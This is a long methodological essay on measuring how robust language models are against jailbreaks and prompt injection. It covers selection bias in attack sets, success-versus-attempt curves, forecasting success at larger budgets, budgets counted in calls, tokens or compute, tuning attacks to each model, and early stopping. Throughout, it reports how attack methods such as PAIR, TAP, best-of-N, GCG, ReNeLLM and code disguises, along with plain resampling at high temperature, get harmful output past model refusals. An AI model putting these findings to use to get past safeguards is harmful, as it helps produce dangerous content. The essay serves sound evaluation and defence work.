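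The choice of attacks probably did not distort this result much. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the researchers kept up to five successful attacks for each combination of 44 harmful behaviours and 22 models. They kept 4,700 of a possible 4,840, so most models must have contributed close to the maximum of 220. The attacks built against any one model would then make up just under 5% of the set. Even if those attacks succeeded against that model 50 percentage points more often than the others did, they would raise its overall rate by only about 2 points. Two of the 19 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so this small increase did not apply to them.

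The small number of models is a bigger limitation. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success. If the comparison included all 19 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.17. More capable models might therefore be substantially harder to attack, or slightly easier. Dziemian and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.31 from only 13 models.

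Still, capability doesn't guarantee robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA's hardest subset, but attacks in the later competition succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Researchers who build tests of ability had the same selection problem several years earlier. As language models began to outscore people on standard tests, some researchers made harder tests by removing questions that a particular model could answer easily. Others asked people to write questions until the model got one wrong.

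Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter four sets of questions, then tested all the models on the questions that remained. One set, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter, partly because their scores were close together.

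Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool particular models. The target in the second and third rounds was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did about as well as guessing on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. Phang and colleagues could check this for only two target models, so they treat it as suggestive. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, because the questions were chosen for having fooled the target model. It treats the fairness of comparisons between models as a largely separate issue.

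Filtering also kept more of the questions whose answers people disagreed about. Attack sets have a similar weakness, because an attack can enter the set when a judge wrongly counts it as a success. To reduce such errors, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* applied a stricter judge before choosing its attacks.

Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a reasoning test built to be difficult for certain reference models, warns that a fair comparison between those and other models "may not be possible". It predicts that the problem will disappear when newer versions of the reference models arrive. This may be optimistic, since models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses in Gray Swan's earlier competition.

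*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, considers the opposite possibility, that models used to filter the questions might gain an advantage. One of its checks compares a filtering model with others in the same family. This comparison is more informative than one between different families, which may differ in safety for other reasons, but it would miss any advantage that the whole family shares.

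### Comparing the remedies

For the equally vulnerable Models A and B, suppose the tester also tries 1,000 similar attacks on B and keeps the 95 that work. The tester can now make several comparisons:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from A, counting the original successes | 100% | 18% |
| Attacks from A, run again on both | 29% | 18% |
| Equal numbers of attacks from A and B, run again | 23% | 23% |
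| Only attacks from the other model | 18% | 18% |
| 1,000 new attacks on each model | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last three methods correctly show a tie, but they can disagree when one model is more robust than the other.

Leaving out attacks sourced from the model being scored is a good way to estimate the danger from attackers who reuse published jailbreaks. But each model then faces a different set of attacks, and the most robust model avoids some of the strongest. In the competition, for example, every model except Opus 4.5 would face the 44 attacks sourced from Opus 4.5. A tester comparing two models can solve this by leaving out the attacks sourced from either one. It may also be wise to leave out attacks from close relatives, since Sonnet's were the only ones from another model that worked on Opus more than 10% of the time.

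Pooling attacks evenly gives every source model the same influence, but few attacks come from robust models. Taking equal numbers from all 13 models in the competition would leave only 572 attacks, 44 from each. The tester could instead keep all 2,679 and weight them so that each source model counts equally. The attacks built against Opus 4.5 would then add at least 3.8 points to its rate, which is more than its whole unweighted rate of 2.5%. This weighting would be reasonable if the tester wants to know about attackers who are equally likely to have prepared for any of the 13 models, but it would be unfair to Opus 4.5 in a comparison with a new model that none of the attacks were built against.

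A table with a row for each source and a column for each target lets readers calculate all of these rates. It also shows how much worse each model does on attacks built against it. Filling in this table for the competition took about 39,000 runs, and some cells are still imprecise. For a cell with 44 attacks and a 50% success rate, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either way. Running each attack several times would reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from the models' random variation.

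None of these methods helps much if a developer has already trained on the attacks. The best remedy is new attacks, preferably from people or software the developer hasn't worked with. They also test most directly how each model would hold up against someone determined to break it, because the attackers look for that model's particular weaknesses. This is the most expensive option, and the comparison is fair only if the attackers put equal effort into each model.

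## Setting an equal attack budget

Once testers have chosen the goals and the attacks, they need to give each model the same attack budget, because different attempt limits alone can reverse a ranking. But results from a test with ten attempts per goal apply only to an attacker who makes ten attempts, and the models might rank differently against an attacker who makes 100.

A success-versus-budget curve shows the result for both attackers. It plots the share of goals achieved at each budget up to a maximum, so its points are ASR@1, ASR@2 and so on. To draw it, the tester records which attempt first succeeded on each goal. ASR@10 is then the share of goals whose first success came on or before the tenth attempt, and a test with 100 attempts per goal also gives the result for every smaller budget. (An adaptive attacker who knows that 100 attempts are available might start more patiently than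 one who has only ten, so the early part of the curve can be too low for an attacker in a hurry.)

If the attempts do not build on one another, the tester can get a more precise curve by making all n attempts at every goal, even after one succeeds. If c of the n attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a goal with two successes in 100 attempts, this gives 19% for a budget of ten. The average over all goals is ASR@10.

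### Why the curve bends

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every goal has the same chance of success, p. Real models usually give way easily on some goals and almost never on others. If p varies, the expected ASR@k is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the goals, and two models with similar rates at one attempt can end up far apart:

| Attempts per goal | Model A: 5% chance on every goal | Model B: 80% chance on a tenth of goals, 0% on the rest |
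|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Model B looks worse in a test with one attempt per goal, but Model A has the higher attack success rate when the test allows two or more. For almost all the goals where B is vulnerable, the first attempt succeeds, and further attempts at the other goals fail.

If attempts are independent, variation in success rate between goals can only lower the later points on the curve for a given ASR@1, so the constant-p formula gives an upper limit. The lower limit is ASR@1 itself, which would apply if attacks always succeeded on some goals and never on the others.

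These limits can be very wide. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, ranks 54 models by the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds on the first attempt. That chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With 100 independent attempts, Astra's rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%, and Neon's from 5.7% to nearly 100%. Astra did better against a single attempt, but these figures don't show which model would do better against a persistent attacker.

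### Published rates for Claude models

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 provide a test of the constant-p formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

| Attempts | Published rate | Constant p = 4.7% | 7.5% chance on 63% of goals, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
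| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The constant-p formula is roughly right at ten attempts and badly wrong at 100. Dividing the goals into two groups, with a zero chance of success for 37% of them, fits all three figures almost exactly, but this doesn't prove that those goals are impossible. If each attempt at them had a 0.01% chance of success, the overall rate at 100 attempts would hardly change, but the rate at 10,000 attempts would be 86%.

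According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan ran this test with attacks from an earlier public competition. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so the rates probably overstate how often a typical attack succeeds. The attempts were not exact repetitions of one another, which is another reason not to take the two-group model literally.

The same system card reports tests with an adaptive attacker, who had up to 200 attempts to refine each attack. When Opus 4.5 worked as a coding agent with extended thinking, the success rate rose from 0.3% at one attempt to 10.0% at 200. If p were a constant 0.3%, the rate at 200 attempts would be 45%. Learning from earlier failures should make success rise faster than the formula predicts, so differences between goals must have slowed the rise by more than learning sped it up. The pattern is the same for a later model,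 Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a graphical computer environment succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, where the formula would predict practically 100%.

The attack success rate after many attempts can be very imprecise. In the computer-use test of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, every rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals. Extra safeguards lowered the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% at one attempt, but at 200 attempts the rate was higher with the safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%). If there were 14 goals, that difference is a single goal, which is weak evidence that the safeguards did any harm.

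Developers also change the budgets they report. Anthropic used 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts for Opus 4.5, but the figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) are for 1 and 15. Between 1 and 15 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5 and from 0.5% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts. These three models can be compared at 15 attempts, but not with Opus 4.5's 33.6% at 10 attempts, because both the attacks and the budget were different.

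### Repeated sampling as an attack

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that gave one attack 392 tries and a rival method a single try. The first attack generated eight answers under each of 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, and it counted as successful if the best of the 392 answers did. Even if each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 392 would be 98%. A fairer comparison would also have taken the best of 392 prompts from the rival method, which had produced 500 while searching for its final one.

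Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers under each of the 49 settings from two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it slightly above zero on others, so the average stayed about the same but more prompts could succeed at least once in 49 tries. In an extreme case, a model that always complies with the same 20 of 100 requests and refuses the rest scores 20% however often the tester asks, while a model with a 20% chance of complying with each request scores nearly 100% after 49 answers.

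In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts from the 2024 evaluation by Chu and colleagues, without any jailbreak. That evaluation had reported a success rate of 31% with one answer per request. With 50 answers per request at a very high temperature, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the 2024 evaluation had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and many had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages can't be applied to current models, but extra tries can raise the success rate for any model whose answers vary. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a jailbreak show that it beats plain resampling with the same number of answers.

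### Predicting success at budgets nobody has tested

A determined attacker might make thousands of attempts at a goal, more than most testers can run. Extrapolating the curve to that many attempts requires an assumption about how the chance of success varies between goals, especially how many goals have a tiny but non-zero chance.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why those goals matter so much. On any one goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. With p = 5%, it falls from 60% after ten attempts to 0.6% after 100. But in tests of jailbreaks on several models, the share of goals not yet achieved after k attempts shrank much more slowly, approximately following a power law, k^−b, for some constant b. If b is 0.5, ten times as many attempts reduce the remaining share to about a third. They proved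 that this pattern appears when enough goals have success chances close to zero, because those goals make up a growing share of the ones that remain. Llama 3 8B did not follow the pattern because attackers achieved every goal within the budget.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A smaller α puts more goals close to zero. For a large number of attempts N, the model gives

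ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The tester makes n attempts at each goal, finds the α and β that best fit the number of successes on each one, and then extrapolates. The version that usually worked best starts from the measured rate at n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose attackers achieve 80% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The remaining 20% should shrink by a factor of 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, by the thousandth attempt, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 92%. If α were 0.2, it would be 87%. (The paper remarks that risk grows quickly when α is small, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

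Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each goal's observed success rate into the constant-p formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method fails because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will have no successes in 100 attempts about 60% of the time, but it will almost certainly have at least one in 1,000.

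SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% for an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that reached 88.6%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model at 60% from one at 90%, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

The experiment tested SABER on two models that were both easy to break, with attack success rates above 70% at 1,000 attempts in every case, so the results may not carry over to much more robust models. SABER also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures. Its parameters α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and list of goals, and testers have to re-estimate them if any of these changes.

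The Beta distribution may also have the wrong shape. It implies that attackers will eventually achieve every goal, which would be wrong for a model that never complies with some requests. Schaeffer and colleagues used a closely related distribution and found that it fitted well only with a third parameter, because even the easiest goal often had a success chance of no more than 1% or 10%. Feng, Liu and colleagues report that the plain Beta distribution fitted their data.

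The Opus 4.5 figures show that extrapolation can overestimate the success rate at higher attempt counts. With α = 1 and β = 20, the Beta model's exact prediction is ASR@k = k/(k + 20). This gives 4.8% at one attempt and 33% at ten, both very close to the published rates, but 83% at 100 attempts, where the published rate was 63%. SABER would normally use the count of successes on every goal, which is more information than two averages, but ten attempts per goal would still reveal little about the goals that resist the first hundred. A tester who publishes an extrapolated rate should label it as a forecast and say how many attempts it came from.

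### How the budget and the attack change the ranking

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 jailbreak methods with the same limit on calls to the tested model. They counted every answer the model generated as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and any answers an attack used to warm up. Three of the methods, averaged over five models and 100 goals, had these success rates:

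| Calls per goal | TAP | BoN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP beat BoN at five calls, tied with it at 30 and lost at 100. Among the eight methods with full curves, PAIR ranked last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. On a second list of 200 goals for Llama-3.1-8B, TAP again led BoN at five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) and trailed it at 100 (91.5% to 96.0%).

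Equal budgets don't settle which *model* is safer either, because the answer can depend on the attack. On the list of 200 goals, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had these success rates within 100 calls:

| Attack | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| BoN | 54.5% | 71.0% |
| PAIR | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 22.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 98.5% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o looks safer under BoN and much less safe under PAIR. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, and under each attack the models ranked in the same order on the other list of goals. GPT-4o had the higher rate under nine of the 11 methods.

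That count isn't enough to conclude that gpt-oss-120b is safer, because an attacker can choose a method that works better than average. An attacker using ReNeLLM would achieve nearly every goal on either model, and the two are practically tied at 100 calls, so that budget is too large to separate them under this attack. ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.8 calls on GPT-4o and 7.1 on gpt-oss-120b, so a smaller budget might show a real difference.

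Reporting the best of several methods for each goal also increases the budget. An attacker who tried all 11 methods on one goal could make up to 821 calls, with 100 for each of eight methods and 21 in total for the other three, which consist of a few fixed templates. A tester who wants the result for 100 calls has to divide those calls among the methods or choose one method beforehand.

If one model's curve is lower at every budget and under every attack, the ranking is easy to defend up to the largest budget tested. If the curves cross, the tester should report where they cross and the ranking on each side. He and colleagues checked their curves by repeatedly drawing new lists of goals at random from the original list. The general pattern persisted, but the intervals for some methods overlapped at particular budgets. A crossing between two close curves may therefore be noise.

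### What to count

Equal numbers of attempts or calls can involve very different amounts of effort. An "attempt" might be one message or a long conversation. The Gray Swan tracker's totals for its public competitions count each user message as an attempt, while the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied counted each whole chat as one.

| Unit | When it is most useful | Main weakness in a comparison |
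|---|---|---|
| Calls to the tested model | The attacker faces rate limits or may lose the account | Ignores the length of each exchange and the attacker's other work |
| Tokens (pieces of text) | Attacks involve long documents or conversations | Depends on how much the tested model writes |
| Computation | The attacker runs a downloaded model | Rises with the size of the tested model |
| Money | The attacker pays for access | Changes whenever a company changes its prices |
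| Hours | People write the attacks | Depends on their skill and experience |

He and colleagues prefer to measure the budget in calls because every attack that works through ordinary access must make them and anyone can count them. Companies also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. But He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out tokens, prices and the time people spend writing templates.

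Counting calls to the tested model also leaves out the work done by an attacker's own language model. To achieve 60% of goals on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed only one call to the tested model per goal, but about 17 calls to the attacker's model. PAIR needed up to 13 calls to the tested model and about seven to the attacker's. ReNeLLM would suit an attacker who fears losing an account, while PAIR might suit one with little computing power. It is sensible to report the two kinds of call separately, as He and colleagues do.

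A token budget would allow fewer attempts against a model that reasons at length than against one that answers briefly. If one model writes 3,000 tokens per answer and another writes 1,000, the same budget allows a third as many attempts against the first. That is realistic for an attacker who pays by the token, but it does little to measure how readily either model complies.

Giving each model the same budget in money has a similar problem. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of complying on every attempt, and an attempt costs one cent on the first and ten cents on the second. Ten dollars per goal buys 1,000 attempts on the first model, which achieve nearly every goal, and 100 attempts on the second, which achieve 63% of them. If the second company cut its price to one cent, its model would look much less safe, although the model had not changed.

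Hours are the natural unit for human attackers, and one team can fairly give two models equal time. But people learn as they work, so a team that spends 40 hours on Model A and then 40 on Model B will probably attack B more skilfully. The team should alternate between the models or randomise the order. The time an automated attack takes depends heavily on the hardware.

### Computation and the size of the model

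Measuring computation puts very different attacks on one scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the basic arithmetic operations that an attack uses. Processing L tokens with a model that has N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes about 2NL operations, so 250 tokens on a model with 7 billion parameters take about 3.5 trillion. The count for each step of an attack includes the operations used by the tested model, the judge and, for some methods, an attacker's model. One method, GCG, also runs 128 candidate prompts through the tested model at every step.

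Their risk-compute curve plots the share of goals achieved against the average computation spent per goal. They summarise it by the computation at which an attack first achieves half of the goals. One comparison was between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of the same model with extra safety training, with up to ten steps per goal:

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Trillions of operations to reach 50%: Qwen3-4B | SafeRL |
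|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training made PAIR succeed less often and require more computation, and it had a small effect in the same direction on JailBroken. SafeRL was clearly less robust to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its training covered attacks in natural language but not the odd strings of text that GCG produces. The PAIR curves also cross, because Qwen3-4B was more robust at low levels of computation. Whether the safety training helped therefore depends on both the attack and the budget.

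The full curve of success rate against attack budget is more informative than the budget needed to reach 50% success. The paper reports this budget as infinite when an attack achieves fewer than half the goals within ten steps, but GCG still achieved 36% of the goals on Qwen3-4B and might have reached 50% with more steps.

A more serious objection is that these compute totals include the tested model's own computation, so a larger model looks harder to attack than a smaller one even if both fail equally easily. If a 70-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model fail on exactly the same attempts, running the larger model adds ten times as much compute to the total.

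On Qwen2.5, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the 7-billion-parameter version as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger version has 14 times as many parameters, so most of that increase would have appeared even if GCG had needed the same number of steps on both. The larger version was still harder to break at an equal number of steps, as GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. With JailBroken, computation nearly tripled, while the success rate only fell from 99% to 94%.

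Including the tested model's computation in the attack budget makes sense for an attacker who has downloaded the model and must pay to run it, but much less for someone who uses it through a company's website, because the company does the computing. Such an attacker can also develop attacks on a small model and transfer them. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the attacks achieved 15% of goals on Qwen3-8B, and the search itself took no more computation than it would have for a smaller target. For closed models, nobody outside the company can reliably calculate how much computation the model uses, since companies rarely disclose how many parameters their models have.

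The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL because the two models are the same size. For models of different sizes, a tester can report the attacker's own computation and the number of calls to the tested model as two separate budgets.

### Tuning the attack to each model

Equal budgets can still be unfair if the attack suits one model better than another. He and colleagues built an attack called ReCode and allowed it 20 calls per goal. It achieved 85% of goals on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then removed one component, which disguises the request as computer code:

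| Version of the attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| Without the code disguise | 49% | 70% | 57% |

The disguise made the attack more effective against GPT-5 and Gemini but less effective against Claude. It also caused the access service's content filter to block 40.4% of calls to Claude, compared with 15.1% without it. An attacker who prepared for Claude would presumably drop the disguise, so the full version makes Claude look safer than it is relative to the others. Claude still has a lower rate than Gemini when each faces the version that works better against it, but the gap shrinks from 34 points to 23.

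Taking the best version for each model would give the attacker up to 40 calls per goal instead of 20, because both versions have to be tried. The better of two measured rates also tends to be partly luck. The tester can instead set aside some goals for tuning. For example, an attacker might get 2,000 calls per model to adapt the attack on 20 practice goals, then have to use the final version on 200 new goals with 20 calls each. The result would describe an attacker with a known amount of preparation, and no model would look safer just because the attack was designed for a different one.

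The budget should also include the calls used to tune the attack. If tuning takes 2,000 calls, it adds ten calls per goal across 200 goals, but for an attacker with only one goal, it takes up by far the largest share of the budget. To measure how well each model resists criminals who use the same ready-made tool on every model, the tester should use the same untuned attack on all of them.

Equal tuning budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks. When He and colleagues replaced one small attacker model with another, AutoDAN's average success rate on the 200 goals rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, with the same number of calls allowed. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its strategies based on the tested model's replies, did poorly on the gpt-oss models, possibly because their refusals were too uniform to guide its choices. A different attacker might not need varied replies. Using several unrelated attack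 methods, each with its own equal tuning budget, makes it less likely that one method's weakness will determine which model looks safer.

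## Choosing when to stop testing

An attack budget limits how much effort a tester may put into attacks, but many tests end before the budget runs out. A tester may move on from a goal after the first successful attack, end a model's test once the result seems clear enough, or end a comparison once the difference between two models looks significant. All three save effort, but they can distort the results in different ways.

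### Stopping at the first success on a goal

Suppose an attacker has up to 100 attempts at a goal and succeeds on the seventh. The goal counts toward ASR@100 regardless of the other 93 attempts, so stopping there doesn't change that rate or the rate at any smaller budget. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a tester who stops at the first success makes an average of about ten attempts per goal instead of 100.

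Stopping does distort the success rate *per attempt* if the tester calculates a rate for each goal and averages them. A goal whose first success comes on attempt N gets a rate of 1/N. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the average of 1/N is

p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 10%, this is 0.1 × 2.303/0.9, or about 26%. One goal in ten succeeds immediately and scores 100%, which alone adds 10 points to the average, and no run of bad luck can score below zero to make up for it.

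The bias also shrinks the differences between models. For p = 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, so a model that is ten times as hard to break as the 10% model appears only about five and a half times as hard.

Dividing all successes by all attempts fixes the problem if every goal is equally difficult. With 50 goals and p = 10%, the tester needs about 500 attempts to get 50 successes. (This still overestimates the rate very slightly. Subtracting one from both totals removes the bias.) But if goals differ in difficulty, the hard ones use up most of the attempts and pull the pooled rate down:

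| Method | Every goal has p = 10% | Half have p = 50%, half have p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True average chance per attempt | 10% | 27.5% |
| Average of 1/N | 26% | 43% |
| All successes divided by all attempts | 10% | 9% |
| Share of goals that succeed on the first attempt | 10% | 27.5% |
| Same number of attempts at every goal | 10% | 27.5% |

(The table assumes a large number of goals and, for the methods that stop early, no limit on attempts. Goals that reach a limit without a success need the methods of survival analysis.)

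The last two methods are unbiased in both cases. Using only first attempts takes little effort but discards a lot of data, so a tester who mainly wants a per-attempt rate should make the same number of attempts at every goal.

Even for ASR@k, a judge's false alarm can end the attempts at a goal too early. If a person later finds that the response flagged as a success on attempt 7 was harmless, nobody knows whether any of attempts 8 to 100 would have worked. The tester should check each apparent success before moving on, or be ready to resume the attempts.

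### Ending a model's test when the tester is satisfied

Suppose a developer wants to show that attacks succeed on no more than 10% of goals, but the true rate is 12%. A test with 100 goals will still pass about 33% of the time. If the developer also checks after 50 goals and stops if the observed rate is 10% or less, the chance of passing rises to 51%, because the developer accepts a passing result at 50 goals but keeps testing after a failing one.

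Red teams often stop testing once they have broken the model, and report how long it took. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described searches for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model and over seven hours to break the later one, which the Institute summarises as about 40 times more expert effort. Both searches concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

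With only one search per model, the figure of 40 is very uncertain. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of the search, a model that takes two hours to break on average would be broken within 10 minutes in 8% of searches and take more than seven hours in 3%. Under this assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. (The observed ratio divided by the true one falls below x with probability x/(1 + x), so the limits are 42/39 and 42 × 39.) If five independent searches per model gave the same ratio of average times, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 156. Experts who follow a methodical routine may have less variable times, but one search per model can't show whether they do.

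The two searches also involved different work. Davies (2025), the head of the Institute's red team, explains in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time somebody else spent inventing that attack, whereas the seven hours include developing a new one. If inventing the first attack had taken five hours, the ratio of total effort would be about 1.4. The Institute's ratio is still relevant to how quickly a well-informed expert could break each model at the time, but it doesn't measure how much harder it had become to discover a new weakness.

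The testers may also have improved between the two searches. Davies says that the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A more skilled team would have broken the second model faster than the original team would have, so in this respect the ratio of 40 may be too low.

The second model was plausibly harder to break, especially since several companies had added layers of safeguards by then. The multiplier is much less certain. Davies calls the time to attack a "pretty rough metric", and the Institute says its report is not meant to compare specific models or developers. Davies also says one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that recent models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

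The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This newer figure can't be compared directly with the seven hours, because the requests concerned hacking instead of biology. None of these published times comes with a measure of how much individual testers differ.

### Running the same search on every model

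An alternative is to decide on the whole search in advance and complete it for every model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They prepared 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

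| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

When the search finds jailbreaks, the average cost per jailbreak is the total spending divided by the number found. A single lucky discovery therefore affects the result much less than it would in a search that stops at the first success.

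The results also show how much the searcher matters. Per attack tried, the expert's set was about 12 times as productive as random search on Grok and 26 times as productive on Gemini. A comparison that used random search on one model and an expert on the other could easily give the wrong ranking. (The study used only one expert, so it doesn't show how much experts differ from each other.)

To save money, Timm and colleagues stopped testing an attack on a given model and area if it worked on fewer than four of the first eight requests. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail this screen about 3% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would fail it 94% of the time. The same rule applied to every model, so it probably had little effect on the comparison.

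The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on when the attacker is assumed to stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking. A second calculation in the full report assumes that the attacker screens attacks one at a time, checks promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first confirmed jailbreak. It also adjusts for attacks that closely resemble one another. This attacker would spend $206, or $954 without the initial screen. The choice of calculation changes the cost far more than the ranking.

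A completed search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although none of the 1,500 attacks had produced one. The $14,000 bound applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's random search.

### Looking at the results too often

A significance test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally safe models 5% of the time. If the tester repeats the test as results come in and stops when it finds a difference, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. As Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published work on this problem in 1969. McPherson later made it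 accessible to doctors in a two-page note. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for equally spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A dashboard that recalculates significance after each of 1,000 goals would more likely than not show a significant difference at some point, even if the models did not really differ.

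Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had looked at interim results in 33, and that most had no stopping rule. AI testers face similar temptations. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that runs are "routinely stopped early" because of budget limits, interim results or a company's withdrawal of a model.

Stopping at a significant difference also tends to exaggerate its size, because testing is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 medical trials that researchers had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that they had not. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials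 as in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show about 43%.

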